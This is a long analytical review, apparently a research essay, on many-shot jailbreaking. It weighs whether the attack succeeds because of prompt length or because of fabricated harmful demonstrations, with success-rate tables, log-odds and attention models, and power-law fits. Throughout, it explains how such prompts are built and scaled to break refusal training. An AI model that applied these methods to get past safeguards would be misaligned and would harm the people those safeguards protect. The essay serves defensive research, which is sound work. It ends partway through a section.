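# Context length versus demonstration content as the cause of many-shot jailbreak success

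## Many-shot jailbreaking and the question of what makes it work

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on large language models. An attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges, often hundreds, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts a real harmful question at the end. A model that refuses this question when it stands alone may answer it after reading the exchanges. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the attack on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. It failed completely with 5 invented exchanges and worked consistently with 256.

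A many-shot jailbreak prompt is very long and full of examples of an assistant doing what it should not. Researchers disagree about which of these makes the attack work. Anil and colleagues attribute its success to the model imitating the examples. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the length, and reports that harmless or even meaningless text can have the same effect. A filter that looks for harmful examples will help if the examples are the cause, but it will miss the problem if any long text weakens a model's refusals. In that case, refusals would also be weaker for people who paste in a long report with no intention of attacking the model.

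Many-shot jailbreaking still works on models newer than those Anil and colleagues tested. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) examines models that take both images and text, and reports that attack success rose with the number of harmful examples on every system tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5.

### Tokens, refusals and learning from the prompt

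A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, and a prompt's context length is the number of tokens it contains. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly a long essay. By April 2024 some held 1,000,000 or more. The attack depends on this growth because the harmful exchanges that Kim and colleagues collected average about 248 tokens each, and a 4,000-token window has room for only sixteen of them.

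After its initial training, a model continues any text it receives. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further on conversations. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the format, which uses special markers to separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. The model learns to treat each differently. User messages can contain anything, including harmful requests, while the assistant's replies follow the user's instructions within certain limits.

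Refusal training sets those limits. Developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, in this case harmful requests paired with refusals (*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 2026). A jailbreak is any prompt that gets a model past this training.

In-context learning is a model's adoption of a pattern shown in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Ackerman and Panickssery give the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French translations, which leads the model to translate the next English word without being told to. Anthropic regards many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of this process, in which the pattern is an assistant that answers everything. Anil and colleagues support this view by showing that the attack and ordinary in-context learning both improve with more examples according to a power law.

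### How the prompt is laid out

Kim and colleagues divide the prompt into three parts. The first is an instruction that tells the model what role to play. The second is a series of shots, or demonstrations, each of which is an invented question-and-answer exchange. A harmful demonstration pairs a harmful question with a compliant answer, and a harmless demonstration pairs an ordinary question with a helpful answer. The third is the target request, the only question whose answer the researchers score.

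An instruction can make a jailbreak succeed without any shots. Kim and colleagues tested three instructions: an ordinary one asking for a helpful chatbot, a role-play one, and a publicly circulating jailbreak text. With no shots, the jailbreak text succeeded on 86.7% of target requests against Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, while the ordinary instruction succeeded on none. The role-play instruction, which they used for most of their later experiments, succeeded on its own on about 3% of requests against the same model but about 36% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Any effect of the shots therefore has to be measured against these starting rates, and findings about length from the role-play experiments apply to length combined with that instruction.

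### Three measures that can disagree

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of target requests for which a judge, usually another language model, rules the answer harmful. Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which classified answers correctly 96% of the time in their checks. They scored 50 target requests, so each request changes the rate by two percentage points. They also excluded every request that the models they screened would answer under the ordinary instruction, so the starting rate was near zero by design. Anil and colleagues had Claude 2.0 sort answers into refusals and potentially harmful responses, and its classifications matched about 98% of 2,000 hand labels.

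The compliance rate is the share of target requests that the model does not refuse, whether or not the answer contains anything harmful. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) measured it on 1,404 harmful requests, using a separate model, WildGuard, to detect refusals.

The negative log-likelihood requires no judge, because the model never has to write an answer. The researcher takes a harmful answer that already exists and calculates how probable the model finds that exact text after reading the shots and the question. Anil and colleagues define it as

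$$\text{NLL} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n, q^*)\right]$$

where $q_1, a_1$ to $q_n, a_n$ are the questions and answers of the $n$ shots, $q^*$ is the target request, $a^*$ is the fixed harmful answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many such combinations. A lower value means that the answer is likelier.

When a model neither refuses nor helps, a jailbreak can be counted as successful even though the model didn't comply. In an extreme case from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three models. The attack scored 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% when a judge model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 answers from one of the models, Vicuna,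 and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

The gap between the two measures looks much smaller for attacks that rely on demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a prompt with twenty harmful demonstrations, which scored 40% on Vicuna by the absence of refusal phrases and 44% by the judge. Both measures stayed at or near zero on the other two models. This is somewhat reassuring for experiments with harmful shots, but less so when the prompt contains 100,000 tokens of nonsense, because a model could plausibly drift into an answer that is neither a refusal nor useful to an attacker. The judge's instructions then matter a good deal. Kim and colleagues asked their judge to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, and told it that an accepting answer was probably harmful, so their attack success rate is close to a compliance rate.

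The negative log-likelihood can diverge from both of the other measures. Suppose a harmful answer is 100 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, for a negative log-likelihood of 69.3. If the shots raise each probability to 0.6, the negative log-likelihood drops to 51.1 and the whole answer becomes about 80 million times more likely. Yet the model might still begin its own reply with an apology. A refusal usually appears in the first few words, while the negative log-likelihood adds up contributions from every token, including the many later ones that become easier to predict once the model has seen the style and layout of the answers in the shots.

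The clearest real case is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. As Kim and colleagues added harmful demonstrations, the likelihood of harmful answers rose steadily, but attack success stayed close to zero over most of the range. Under the ordinary instruction, the model gave harmful answers to one in fifty target requests with no shots, and to none with 1 to 512 shots. Under the role-play instruction, success reached 10% at two shots and was zero from four shots onward. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust negative log-likelihood, which they say tends to fall as a context grows in any case. Anil and colleagues had favoured the measure because it registers a change in the model while successful attacks are still too rare to count. Both points are fair. A falling negative log-likelihood shows that the shots are pushing the model towards the harmful answer, but not whether they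 have pushed it far enough to give it.

The near-zero success rate that Kim and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B does not carry over to every many-shot prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery attacked the same model, and at 48 shots it was highly susceptible according to their two judge models. Formatting probably explains the difference. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the model's own role markers with made-up labels, the attack stopped working on three of their four datasets, with no other defence in place. Kim and colleagues describe their shots as using the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:", which would resemble the made-up ones. They also drew their shots from a mixture of public datasets, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery took the shots and the target request from the same dataset. Neither team ran the other's set-up, so this explanation remains a guess.

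### Why length and content are hard to tell apart

In the standard attack, every added shot makes the prompt longer and adds another example of harmful compliance. Going from 256 to 512 of the harmful demonstrations that Kim and colleagues collected adds 256 examples and about 64,000 tokens. A graph of attack success against the number of shots would look the same with tokens on the horizontal axis, and more data from the same kind of prompt could not separate the effect of length from the effect of the demonstrations. Anil and colleagues wrote that the attack scales with context length, but the graphs below that statement use the number of shots.

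The way out is substitution. Researchers keep the prompt at the same length and replace the harmful demonstrations with something else. If success survives the swap, the harmful content was not necessary. They can also keep the harmful demonstrations and change how many tokens they occupy. These are the main materials that researchers have put in the prompt:

| Material | What fills the space before the target request | What is missing compared with the standard attack |
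|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions | Nothing; this is the standard attack |
| Harmless | Ordinary questions with helpful answers, from a public dataset | Any harmful content |
| Off-topic | Harmful exchanges about a different kind of harm from the target request | The match in subject |
| Repeated | The same exchange, harmful or harmless, copied over and over | Variety |
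| Meaningless | Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as dummy text, as exchanges or as running text | Any meaning |
| Continuous prose | 116 essays by the investor Paul Graham, end to end | Harmful content and the question-and-answer form |

Some of these swaps remove less than they seem to. A harmless demonstration still shows an assistant doing what a user asked, and Dai and Patel treat it as an open question whether a model learns from such examples a general habit of compliance that carries over to harmful requests. If it does, success with harmless shots could still come from in-context learning of that broader habit. The words of meaningless exchanges don't teach compliance, but the exchanges keep the pattern of a question followed immediately by an answer. Essays don't have that pattern either, so of the conditions in the table they come closest to isolating length.

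The substitutes also have to be the same length as the harmful demonstrations, or length will again confound the comparison. Kim and colleagues' full prompts of harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, nonsense and essays all come to between 126,000 and 129,000 tokens, and their harmful and harmless exchanges average 248 and 245 tokens each. Dai and Patel instead cut every demonstration to at most 2,000 characters. This removes the longest ones, but two prompts with the same number of shots can still differ in length when the harmful and harmless exchanges come from different datasets.

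## What a length explanation and a content explanation each predict

Swapping one kind of text for another can settle the question only if each explanation predicts a specific result beforehand. They don't always do so. Kim and colleagues, who attribute the attack's success to length, also suggest that the model develops a general tendency to respond, whatever the question. But if the model picks up that tendency from seeing an assistant respond, it is learning from the demonstrations, so this suggestion is a version of the content explanation.

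### Shots as evidence about the assistant

The content explanation builds on a theory of in-context learning from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In this theory, the examples in a prompt share a hidden concept, which the model infers and uses to continue the text. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) derives a learning curve from the same idea. The model starts with a prior, a probability for each task it might be facing, and updates it with each example. With enough examples, nearly all the probability ends up on the task that fits them best.

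*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* applies this to jailbreaks. It assumes that a safety-trained model still has two modes of behaviour, a safe one and a harmful one, and that training has made the harmful mode improbable without removing it. Each shot is more probable under one mode than the other, or equally probable under both. The model combines this evidence with its starting odds, and the result determines how it treats the target request. In logarithms, the pieces of evidence add up:

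$$\ell_k = \ell_0 + w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_k$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the log-odds of the harmful mode before any shots, and $\ell_k$ is the log-odds after $k$ of them. Zero means even odds, and negative values favour the safe mode. The weight $w_i$ is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the $i$-th shot is under the harmful mode, divided by how probable it is under the safe one. (Strictly, each shot's probability also depends on the shots before it.)

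To illustrate the shape of the curve with invented numbers, suppose that the log-odds start at −8, a probability of about 0.03%, and that every harmful shot adds 0.1. The probability is 1.8% after 40 shots, 50% after 80, and 98% after 120. Because the behaviour changes rather suddenly even though the evidence grows steadily, a test that stopped at 40 shots would find almost no successful jailbreaks.

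A harmless shot, by contrast, adds zero because an assistant in the harmful mode would answer a cooking question much as a safe one would, making the exchange equally probable under both modes. Dai and Patel similarly note that such examples may be uninformative because the model already complies with ordinary requests. Harmless shots could also subtract if the model predicts mostly harmful questions in a conversation with a harmful assistant, since a cooking question would then be a small sign that this is not one. In the toy case, adding 80 harmless shots worth −0.02 each to 80 harmful ones would lower the probability from 50% to 17%.

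In a looser version of the content explanation, the model learns only a general habit of compliance, and harmless shots push in the same direction as harmful ones. Dai and Patel call the extreme case, in which the two kinds are interchangeable, the total-count hypothesis. Together, the versions of the content explanation can accommodate harmless shots that help the attack, hinder it or do nothing, and this flexibility is a weakness. They can accommodate far fewer results from Lorem Ipsum, because it contains no examples of compliance.

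Copies of one shot should also have less effect than the same number of different shots, because the second copy gives the model little new information. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* subtracts a redundancy penalty for every pair of similar harmful shots. With a penalty of 0.001 per pair in the toy case, 100 copies raise the log-odds only to −2.95, a probability of 5%. At 200 copies the log-odds fall back to −7.9, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of shots. Copies beyond the hundredth probably wouldn't make a model safer, so the formula is better read as predicting that the effect of repeated shots levels off.

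### Why a constant amount per shot is an idealisation

Even when the shots all differ, each one seems to add less than the one before. In Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, the log-odds after $N$ shots are

$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting value, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ sets how fast it tails off. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the toy case. The odds become even at $N^* = (-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ shots.

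The tailing-off greatly increases the number of shots an attacker needs. If the first shot adds 0.1 and the total grows with the square root of the number of shots, the attacker reaches even odds at 6,400 shots, compared with 80 if every shot added 0.1. Those 6,400 shots would take about 1.6 million tokens at the average length of Kim and colleagues' harmful exchanges. A weak result with a few hundred shots is therefore little evidence against the content explanation unless someone has first estimated $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ for the model being tested.

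Bigelow and colleagues fitted this curve to Llama-3.1-8B and two other small models, using prompts of up to 128 shots in which the assistant answered yes or no in the role of a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. The fitted curves predicted held-out behaviour closely, with a correlation of 0.98 on Llama-3.1-8B. This is good evidence that shots accumulate roughly this way. But choosing "yes" or "no" in character is simpler than writing out an answer that the model has been trained to refuse, so the fit may not carry over to jailbreaks.

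### The target request's share of attention

Kim and colleagues offer no mechanism for the effect of length and list this among their limitations. The best-developed candidate comes from research on attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A model has many attention heads, each of which gives every token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others.

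Refusal depends on a signal inside the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that removing one direction from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads, effectively stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and that adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. The target request has to trigger this signal for the model to refuse. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose that harmful tokens strengthen the signal and harmless tokens weaken it, so refusal fades when harmful tokens are a small part of what the model attends to, an effect they call refusal dilution. Their evidence comes from models that produce long reasoning of their own, so applying it to long prompts is an extrapolation.

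The last step is that a longer prompt leaves less attention for the request. Suppose the request has $m$ tokens, each scoring $s$ higher than the $L$ other tokens in the prompt. Softmax weights are proportional to $e$ raised to the score, so the request's share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{m e^{s}}{m e^{s} + L}$$

With 20 request tokens and no advantage in score ($s = 0$), their share falls from 10% when there are 180 other tokens to 0.016% when there are 128,000. With an advantage of 5, each request token gets 148 times the weight of any other token, and their share is 94% in the short prompt but only about 2% in the long one. At that advantage, if refusal needed a share of at least 5%, it would fail at around 56,000 other tokens, whether these came from 227 harmful exchanges or from a little under half of the Paul Graham essays.

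The request would need an advantage of about 11.6 to keep its 94% share at 128,000 tokens. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the general rule that the advantage must grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that attention must spread out as the number of items grows if the inputs come from a finite set, such as a model's vocabulary.

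A design change can offset this. Standard softmax has no multiplier that varies with context size. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) gave a small model a separate trainable multiplier on its attention scores for each context size up to 1,024 tokens. After training, the multipliers increased with the logarithm of context size, as the formula requires.

The toy model treats all the other tokens alike, wherever they appear, but position matters for jailbreaks. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models use text at the start and end of a long prompt better than text in the middle. The target request comes at the very end, which should protect it to some extent.

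The other omission seems more serious to me, because a jailbroken model has to stop refusing and still answer the question. If the request got almost no attention, the answer would probably be irrelevant rather than harmful. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a small model had to find one relevant document among thousands, and at about a million tokens it picked the right one only 0.2% of the time. A length explanation must therefore also assume that refusal breaks down before comprehension does. That is possible, since individual attention heads in the same model still located the right document more often than the model named it, but the assumption needs its own evidence.

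### Two meanings of dilution

Researchers use "dilution" for two ideas that predict opposite results for harmless shots. One is the mechanism just described, in which more text of any kind dilutes the request and weakens refusal. The other, which is what Dai and Patel mean by the term, is that harmless shots weaken the effect of harmful ones.

The two models predict different results when 80 harmless shots are added to a prompt with 80 harmful shots of similar length. In the attention model with $s = 5$, the request's share falls from about 13% to about 7%, so the attack should get stronger. In the log-odds model, the harmless shots either change nothing or cut the probability to 17%, so the attack should stay the same or get weaker.

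If harmful tokens anywhere in the prompt strengthen the refusal signal, as Zhao and colleagues' premise suggests, then under the dilution explanation a prompt full of harmful exchanges should be less likely to jailbreak a model than one of the same length full of essays. The content explanation predicts the opposite. If only the token count mattered, the two prompts would work equally well.

### Unfamiliar length and overlapping features

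Long prompts could weaken refusal without any dilution, because a model might behave unpredictably at lengths its safety training didn't cover. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, point out that safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen text for harm, are trained almost entirely on short text. To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, they lengthened inputs in two ways. They either surrounded a harmful passage with Wikipedia text, which lowers the harmful share, or repeated the passage until it filled the space, which keeps the share at 100%. Detection got worse in both cases, but almost three times as much with the Wikipedia text.

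That test used classifiers, but the distinction also applies to chat models. If unfamiliar length causes refusal to fail, training on long prompts should restore it even when the request's share of attention stays small. Refusal should also start to fail near the length of the longest prompts used in safety training, which would differ between developers.

Interference is also easy to confuse with dilution. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks can represent more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so some overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), define interference as occurring when a readout along one feature's direction also picks up overlapping features that are active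 on the same input. For example, if the refusal direction had a cosine of −0.1 with a direction for financial prose, a financial feature of strength 10 would lower the refusal reading by 1.

Attention dilution changes how much each token contributes to the model's activations, whereas interference distorts what the model reads out of an existing activation. Interference would also depend on which features the text activates rather than on how long the text is, so essays on many subjects should weaken refusal more than one sentence repeated to the same length.

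*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that interference is enough to make toy models vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen input changes, and linked it to similar weaknesses in vision models. Shi and colleagues regard the role of interference in general deep networks as unresolved. Interference remains a conjecture as an explanation of many-shot jailbreaks, and a length effect should not count as evidence for it.

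### Predictions for each kind of shot

The table compares the stricter form of the content explanation with dilution of the request. Each entry is the expected change in attack success relative to the same instruction and target request with no shots, unless the row gives another comparison.

| What fills the prompt | Content explanation | Length explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful shots | Rises with the number of shots | Rises with the number of tokens |
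| More, shorter harmful shots in the same number of tokens | Higher than with fewer, longer shots | The same |
| Harmful shots on a different subject from the target request | Rises, perhaps by less than with matching shots | Rises as much as with matching shots |
| One harmful shot repeated | Rises a little, then levels off | Rises as much as with varied shots |
| Harmless shots, varied or repeated | No change, or falls | Rises at least as much as with harmful shots |
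| Harmless shots added to a fixed number of harmful ones | No change, or falls, compared with the harmful ones alone | Rises further |
| Meaningless exchanges | No change | Rises |
| Continuous prose | No change | Rises |

Two of these rows are weaker tests than they appear. A long, detailed harmful answer may carry more evidence than a short one, so 128 long shots could work as well as 512 short ones without contradicting the content explanation. The prediction about the subject of the shots is also ambiguous, because it depends on what the model infers from them. A shot about fraud is evidence about a request concerning weapons if the model infers that the assistant answers everything, but it is little evidence if the model infers only that the assistant helps with fraud.

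### Results that would count against each explanation

The strongest evidence against the content explanation would be meaningless text or essays working as well as harmful shots of the same length, on a model that harmful shots clearly jailbreak. Where harmful shots barely work, as in Kim and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B, better results from such filler show that length can weaken refusal, but they are weak evidence about why many-shot jailbreaking succeeds elsewhere.

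The clearest evidence against the length explanation would be a large gap in attack success between harmful shots and other text of the same length. It would also be strong evidence if adding harmless shots to a fixed set of harmful ones lowered success, or if an attack succeeded in a few thousand tokens, since the request still has 60% of the attention at 2,000 tokens when $s = 5$. That figure depends on the invented value of $s$, but a head that can pick out the request at all should be able to do so in a short prompt.

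A drop in attention to the harmful request would not show whether length or content makes a many-shot jailbreak succeed. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, replaced part of a many-shot prompt with a placeholder and then restored the original text in stages, changing the content while keeping the length fixed. As the shots were restored, jailbreak success rose and attention to the request fell. Persuasive shots can evidently draw attention away from the request without making the prompt longer.

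Both toy models also predict a success curve that only rises. Kim and colleagues found that success under the role-play instruction often rose early, dropped, and rose again near the maximum length. Neither model can produce this pattern in its current form.

### Mixed accounts

Length and content could both contribute. Bigelow and colleagues studied a second way of changing a model's behaviour, activation steering, in which the researcher adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs. Steering shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, whatever the number of shots. A long context might act in a similar way, as a steady push away from refusal:

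$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + c(L)$$

where $c(L)$ is the push from a context of $L$ tokens. This extends their formula to length, which they did not test.

Suppose that 128,000 tokens of filler raise the starting log-odds in the toy case from −8 to −4. The filler would then reduce the number of harmful shots needed for even odds from 80 to 40. But filler alone would succeed only 1.8% of the time, so an experimenter might conclude that length has no effect. To detect the effect, researchers would have to vary the number of harmful shots and the number of tokens independently, and compare the results in log-odds rather than percentages.

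The change in success rate also depends on the starting point. The role-play instruction alone reached 36% against Qwen2.5-14B. If that rate is treated as a single probability, its log-odds are about −0.6, and filler that added 1 to the log-odds would raise success to about 60%. Starting from log-odds of −8, the same addition would raise success from 0.03% to 0.09%, a difference that a test with 50 target requests could not detect.

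## Harmful demonstrations and the power law

The content explanation came from experiments with only a few demonstrations. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) put between one and twenty harmful demonstrations in front of a harmful request. They tested GPT-4 and three open chat models of about seven billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen). The target requests came from AdvBench, a public set of about 500 harmful requests. The success rate on GPT-4 was 0% without demonstrations, 1% with five, 46% with ten and 81% with twenty. On Vicuna, which is easier to jailbreak, it rose from 1% without demonstrations to 45% with five and 87% with ten.

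These prompts were short. The open models could read at most 4,096 tokens, and fifteen shots fitted into Vicuna's window, so the average shot was at most about 270 tokens. At that size, GPT-4's twenty shots would total about 5,500 tokens. In the earlier attention example, which used invented constants, refusal failed at around 56,000 tokens. If length alone were enough at 5,500 tokens, any document of about eight pages would stop most of GPT-4's refusals.

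In another test, Wei and colleagues lengthened a prompt of ten harmful exchanges by adding one at the start in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. The attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 87% to 59%.

Their theory is an early form of the log-odds model, in which the harmful mode starts with a small weight $\lambda$ and each harmful shot adds at least $\Delta$ to the log-odds. They prove that the model's expected harmfulness comes within $\epsilon$ of the purely harmful mode's once the number of shots $k$ satisfies

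$$k \geq \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

If the harmful mode's weight $\lambda$ is 0.03% (the starting probability in the earlier toy case) and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bracket is about 11, so an attacker needs about 11 shots if each adds 1 to the log-odds and about 110 if each adds 0.1. Making the harmful mode ten times less likely adds only 2.3 to the bracket, or 23 more shots in the slower case. On this theory, safety training that only lowers $\lambda$ gives little protection once context windows have room for hundreds of shots.

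### From five shots to hundreds

Anil and colleagues tested what happens with hundreds of shots. They had a model without harmlessness training write the harmful exchanges, put them in random order and sent them to the target model together with the target request. They used three kinds of test, mostly on Claude 2.0:

- Malicious requests, such as questions about weapons or disinformation, which the model would normally refuse.
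- Personality questions, which the model answers yes or no, and where one answer indicates a trait such as psychopathy or narcissism.
- Ordinary questions, for instance about buying a guitar, which the assistant in the shots answers with insults.

Success on the malicious requests, by category, was as follows:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
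| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The claim that the attack worked consistently at 256 shots fits the personality and insult tests better than the test of violent or hateful requests. Claude 2.0 gave the malign answer to nearly all the personality questions after more than 128 shots, and it insulted the user over 90% of the time after 256. But with 205 shots, it didn't comply with most of the violent or hateful requests.

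Anil and colleagues saw no plateau on the malicious requests in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, which fairly describes three of the categories. Success on discriminatory requests rose only from 64.5% to 67.6% between 128 and 205 shots, which may be the start of a plateau or may be noise. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests 256 requests per category and a sampling error of about three percentage points.

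The other two tests needed far fewer tokens. Claude 2.0 gave insults more than half the time after about eight shots, and the sample exchanges from that test are a sentence or two long, so eight of them probably come to a few hundred tokens. On the psychopathy questions, all five models that Anil and colleagues tested eventually gave the malign answer almost every time, including Llama 2 70B, which has a context window of only 4,096 tokens.

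Weakened refusal could not explain these results even if the prompts had been long. A question about guitars contains nothing to refuse, and a model that had merely lost its refusals would recommend a guitar, so the insults must come from the shots. But for the same reason, these tests are little help in explaining why a model gives dangerous information that it would otherwise withhold. Length and content are both plausible causes only for the malicious requests, where success needed tens of thousands of tokens.

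A separate group within the team then wrote its own code and ran the attack on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best of the other attacks HarmBench's creators had tried on that model succeeded on 2%.

### The law and its terms

Anil and colleagues fitted a curve to the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer:

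$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of shots. $C$ sets the starting height of the curve and equals the negative log-likelihood after one shot when $K$ is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly further shots reduce the negative log-likelihood. $K$ is the floor that the curve approaches as the attacker adds shots, so if $K$ is above zero, the harmful answer never becomes certain.

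Suppose that $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. After 4 shots, the negative log-likelihood is $10/\sqrt{4} = 5$ nats, so the answer has a probability of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. After 64 shots, the negative log-likelihood is 1.25 nats and the probability is 29%. After 256 shots, they are 0.625 nats and about 54%.

With $K = 0$, taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line, $\log \text{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n$, so researchers call $\log C$ the intercept and $\alpha$ the slope. If a defence doubled $C$ to 20 in the example, the attacker would need 1,024 shots instead of 256 to reach 54%. If it instead halved $\alpha$ to 0.25, the attacker would need 65,536 shots, or about 16 million tokens at the average length of Kim and colleagues' harmful exchanges. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training mostly changed the intercept.

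The formula has no finite value at zero shots, so it can't describe a model's behaviour before the attack begins. An appendix gives a bounded version, $C(1 + n/n_c)^{-\alpha} + K$, which equals $C + K$ with no shots and approaches the simple law once $n$ is well above the constant $n_c$. It fits the psychopathy results better when there are few shots.

The 54% in the example is not an attack success rate. For the malicious requests, the negative log-likelihoods reach hundreds of nats because the answers are long. At 64 shots, any particular answer was still extremely unlikely, even though about a third of the attacks were succeeding in three of the four categories.

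### The case for in-context learning

Anil and colleagues offer three results as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is a form of in-context learning. The main one is that harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve as the attack. As they gave a model more solved examples from six question-answering datasets, covering trivia, logic, common sense and other topics, the negative log-likelihood of the right answer fell as a power law. They infer that similar mechanisms probably produce both curves.

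The similar power laws for harmless tasks and jailbreaks are weaker evidence than they look that demonstration content is the cause. Anil and colleagues ran the harmless tasks on the base model, before the fine-tuning that turned it into Claude 2.0, but ran the jailbreaks on the finished assistant. Power laws are also common in language models. They cite earlier research in which the error on ordinary text fell as a power law in the number of preceding tokens, with no demonstrations involved, so longer context alone might also produce a curve of this shape.

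The data don't favour a power law either. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* fitted four kinds of curve to the behaviour of seven instruction-tuned models, on tasks that included a new many-shot jailbreaking dataset. The average errors ranged from 0.160 for a logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Among small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian curve predicted the rest of a learning curve from its first 5% better than the power law did, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062. That gap matters to an attacker or defender extrapolating from a few shots to hundreds, but it doesn't show which mechanism is at work.

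A derivation in an appendix to Anil and colleagues makes the ambiguity more concrete. They imagine a model in which a single attention head averages summaries of the shots. As the number of shots $n$ grows, the average settles towards a fixed value, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, and it comes from the demonstrations.

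The same appendix describes another mechanism that gives the same exponent. Some attention always goes to the marker at the start of the prompt, and its share also shrinks roughly as $1/n$ as the prompt grows. Any text that competes for attention would have this effect, so length could explain the speed of the curve but not its end point. As the marker's share shrinks, the head's output approaches the average of whatever else it attends to, which would be compliance in a prompt of harmful demonstrations and mock Latin in a prompt of filler text.

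Larger models also learn faster from the shots. Anil and colleagues attacked five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family and found that the bigger ones had larger exponents and needed fewer shots. The content explanation would predict this, because larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks, as Anil and colleagues note in Anthropic's summary. The length explanation gives no obvious reason for a bigger model to refuse less in a long prompt.

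Anil and colleagues fitted power laws to the results of an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on two harmless datasets, TruthfulQA and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The same exponent fitted well at every model size, and larger models had a lower floor. That formula did not work for the psychopathy questions. Jailbreaks therefore speed up with model size while some ordinary in-context learning does not, so the analogy between them is looser than the main results suggest.

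Anil and colleagues also varied the formatting of the shots by swapping the user's and assistant's labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes shifted the power law's intercept considerably but hardly changed its slope. On the content explanation, unfamiliar labels alter the model's starting point, and each further shot then teaches it about as much as before. The changes also seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had not covered such formats.

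They also examined a model's activations while it read conversations in which unrelated words replaced the role labels. They used 1,000 normal conversations to calculate a direction in the activations that separates the user's label from the assistant's. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at the substitute labels moved towards the correct side of that direction. This seems better evidence than the shape of a curve, because the model could only have worked out which word stood for which speaker from the pattern of the exchanges. It shows that the model learns the format from the prompt, but not that this kind of learning defeats the refusals.

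### Shots on a different topic

An attacker who wants dangerous information may have no examples of it to put in the shots. Anil and colleagues therefore tested shots that did not match the target request. When the target requests were about deception, shots about discrimination alone failed, but shots drawn from every category except deception worked as well as shots about deception.

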